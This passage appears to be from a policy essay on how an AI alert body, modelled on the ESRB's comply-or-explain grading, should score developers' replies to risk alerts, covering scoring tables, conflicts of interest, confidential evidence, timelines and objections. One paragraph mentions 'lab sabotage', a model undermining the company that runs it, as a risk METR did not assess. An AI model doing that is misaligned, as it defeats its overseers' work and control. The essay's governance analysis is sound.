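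| Method | Evaluation request withdrawn | Evaluation done another way |
|---|---|---|
| ESRB arithmetic | 0.70, LC | 0.70, LC |
| Split SE grade, no cap | 0.40, PC | 0.70, LC |
| Split SE grade and cap | MN | MN |

The cap produces the same overall grade in both columns, so the body should publish the class of each response next to that grade. In one case an outsider has tested the model, and in the other the body still needs to find a test that works. A withdrawn request should therefore lead to a new one if the risk remains. The European Commission already requires the alert interface to let the scientific panel withdraw or modify an alert it has sent.

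A refusal because of cost fits neither class, because the request made sense, the developer took no other action in its place, and the risk is still there. The body should record the request as excused and leave it out of the score, so that the refusal neither rewards nor punishes the developer.

If the body had also accepted the developer's reason for not restricting access, a developer that had only sent a report would have scored 1.00, or fully compliant, under the ESRB's arithmetic. With the changes, the two safety requests would drop out of the grade, leaving only the report. The body should then publish no overall grade, because it would measure only whether the report arrived on time.

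### A handful of companies and interested experts

An alert about one model produces one reply, so the body cannot compare similar answers as the ESRB's teams do. It could make up for this by writing its standards before the reply arrives and keeping a public file of earlier explanations, including the ones it rejected, with trade secrets removed. Developers would then also know what counts as an acceptable explanation.

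AI developers, unlike central banks, compete for customers, so a developer that restricts its model may lose some to a rival whose model has the same flaw. Whenever possible, the body should test similar models from other developers before it sends an alert, then alert all affected developers at once. This would weaken the competitive excuse for not acting and give the body several replies to compare.

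Conflicts of interest would be harder for an AI alert body to manage than for the ESRB, which only has to keep assessors away from their own country and employer. An AI expert may have consulted for a developer last year, hope to work for one next year or own shares in a rival. The European Commission bans members of the EU's scientific panel from having contracts with developers only during their term, so earlier work appears only in their public declarations of interest. The Commission can also take members off a task if another evaluation they are doing for it could affect their independence. An alert body should go further and bar anyone paid by a developer or its direct competitors in the past two years from judging that developer's explanation. This may rule out some of the best people in a small field, but they could still give evidence.

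The outside evaluators who check claims need a similar rule. The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and it discussed a draft with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an independent evaluator as one free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Once the AI Office's scores exist, an alert body could use them to choose its evaluators.

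Elon Musk has proposed that competing developers test each other's models before release, which is the nearest equivalent to the ESRB's peer assessment. Rivals have the skills and computers to do this, but they gain if a competitor's release is delayed. If each expects the others to test its own models next, they may also agree to test leniently. Dario Amodei of Anthropic instead proposed third-party evaluators with permanent access, and asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. According to Fladgate, the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look like "moat digging", meaning an attempt to keep newcomers out. An alert body that let established developers grade a small competitor would face the same suspicion, and third-party evaluators are the better choice.

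### Evidence that the public cannot see

Much of the evidence for an explanation will be confidential. Test results on break-ins could help attackers, and details of how a developer trained its model could help rivals. The EU's scientific panel would face this problem immediately. When the AI Office obtains documents from a developer at the panel's request, the European Commission gives access only to the rapporteur and contributors for that task, and only for a limited time. So only three of the panel's 60 members might have seen the evidence behind an explanation.

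When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it tried to get around this by giving the company an "assurance checklist" to answer. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) records that the answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading. Written answers are useful because a false one is harder to excuse later than a vague one. They don't help when the company is mistaken, as OpenAI would have been about Hugging Face if someone had asked in time.

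METR also removed some material from the public version of that evaluation, including details and wording of the checklist. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in an online discussion and wrote that none of them affected the conclusions. He thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review a public report that was not meant as "a robust formal oversight artifact". A published grade would be much closer to formal oversight, so a developer should be able to point out trade secrets in a draft but should not have approval over its wording.

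Evaluators also need access that the developer cannot monitor, because a company that sees the tests can fix the model's responses to only those prompts and leave the rest of the problem alone. The European Commission's draft rules for its own model evaluations would let it require developers to switch off logging. Future of Life Institute (2026) argued in its comments that the final rules should also specify what access evaluators get, because the Commission's ability to detect systemic risks depends on that access.

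The body will be unable to check some claims even with good access. When METR evaluated another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it did not assess the risk of "lab sabotage", in which a model undermines the work of the company that runs it. METR thought a convincing assessment might require much deeper collaboration with the developer. If a developer's explanation rests on a claim the body can't check, the body should publish the grade as unverified rather than guess.

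For every explanation it judges, the body should publish which of the four claims the developer made, who checked that claim, and whether the checker saw the original evidence or only the developer's summary. Publishing these details reveals no secrets and lets outsiders decide how far to trust the grade.

### A quick judgement and a later grade

An ESRB assessment takes about a year, and in that time a developer may replace the model in the alert twice. Under the ESRB's Handbook, if a recommendation provides for an interim assessment, the ESRB can use a simplified process that records only whether the addressee complies. An alert body could partly solve the problem of delay by running a similar quick check for every alert and doing the full grading later.

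| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The body sends the alert, with weights, standards and critical requests |
| 3 | The developer states whether it will carry out the critical requests while the body considers its reply |
| 14 | The developer sends its full reply, and the authority gives its decision and reasons |
| 21 | The body publishes a provisional judgement on each request |
| 90 | The body publishes the full grades |

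Only day 14 has a basis in law, which gives the AI Office 14 days to process a complete alert from the EU's panel. The other dates are guesses, and a body would have to adjust them once it knew how long its checks took.

In the provisional judgement, the body would sort each explanation as accepted for now, rejected or not yet checked. A request should stand until the body has accepted the explanation. Under this rule, a developer that turns out to be right may lose a few weeks of revenue. But if the request were suspended during the check, a developer could publish a model's weights, and neither the body nor the developer could get them back, even if the developer received a low grade on day 90.

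Some evidence takes longer than ninety days to produce, but ninety days is too long to wait for a response about some models. A developer could also escape a bad grade by retiring the model and releasing a similar one under a new name, so an alert should also apply to the successor unless the developer shows that the new model lacks the problem.

The ESRB does not have to reopen an assessment, even when it accepted an explanation on a condition, as it did with the European Banking Authority. An alert body should name the events that reopen a grade in advance:

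- The developer releases a more capable version or publishes the weights.
- An incident occurs that the explanation had ruled out.
- The measure that the developer relied on fails or ends.
- A whistleblower, a customer or an outside evaluator contradicts the evidence.

The body cannot watch for all these events alone, but the authority can help, because the AI Office may interview a company's staff during an investigation and was adding 38 people in July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The body would still depend on developers to report new versions honestly, although most releases are public.

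### Objections to grading the replies

Developers may do whatever earns marks. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety plan 5% for oversight, the average of 0% for a board risk committee, which the plan did not mention, and 10% for its other governing bodies. The developer could have raised its score by adding a sentence about a committee, whether or not the committee ever met. An alert body is less exposed to this problem because it asks for a few specific things and sends someone to check them. But a developer could still report perfectly while ignoring the risk. The simplest answer is to take punctuality out of the score and publish it separately. In the worked example, the two safety requests would then have weights of 0.625 and 0.375, and even the ESRB's arithmetic would give 0.625, or PC.

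A harder complaint to answer is that the experts would be judging replies to their own alert. People who have publicly warned about a danger do not like to hear that they misread a test. The ESRB has a similar problem, since its drafters often become assessors, but an authority that disagrees has colleagues on the board that approves the grade, while a developer would not.

The body could ask members who did not work on the alert to judge the reply. But if a panel of 60 needs 31 votes to send an alert, at most 29 members will not have voted for it, and some of those will have voted against it and may be too sympathetic to the developer. Outside evaluators would be better at judging a developer's claim that the finding is wrong, because they can repeat the test. Whether a requested step is disproportionate is more a matter of judgement, so the conflict of interest remains there. The body should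 let the developer publish its objection next to the grade, as the ESRB does. It should also report every year how many of its own requests it has withdrawn, because a count of zero might mean that it is ignoring objections.

A lenient grade could also be worse than no grade. A company could show customers, journalists or a court that independent experts had found its inaction "sufficiently explained", and an authority might use the same words as a reason not to investigate. The absence of IE grades from the ESRB's recent reports makes this a serious worry. Dates and conditions would limit the damage. An acceptance could read "accepted for this version until 1 March, on the evidence of one outside test", which would be hard to use in an advertisement. The body should also state that accepting an explanation does not mean the model is safe and does not bind the authority. But companies would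 still quote only the favourable part, and the body could not stop them.

Finally, a body could publish a letter with its reasons instead of grading a single reply. This is mostly a good argument against the overall grade, because the public learns less from one developer's MN than from a paragraph explaining that the developer refused to restrict a model and gave no figures. Grades for separate requests are more useful, because they force the body to decide whether it accepts each explanation, which it could avoid in a letter by using polite wording. They also let others count how often the body accepts explanations. A new body could start with those grades and add an overall grade only once it had sent enough alerts to compare the replies.
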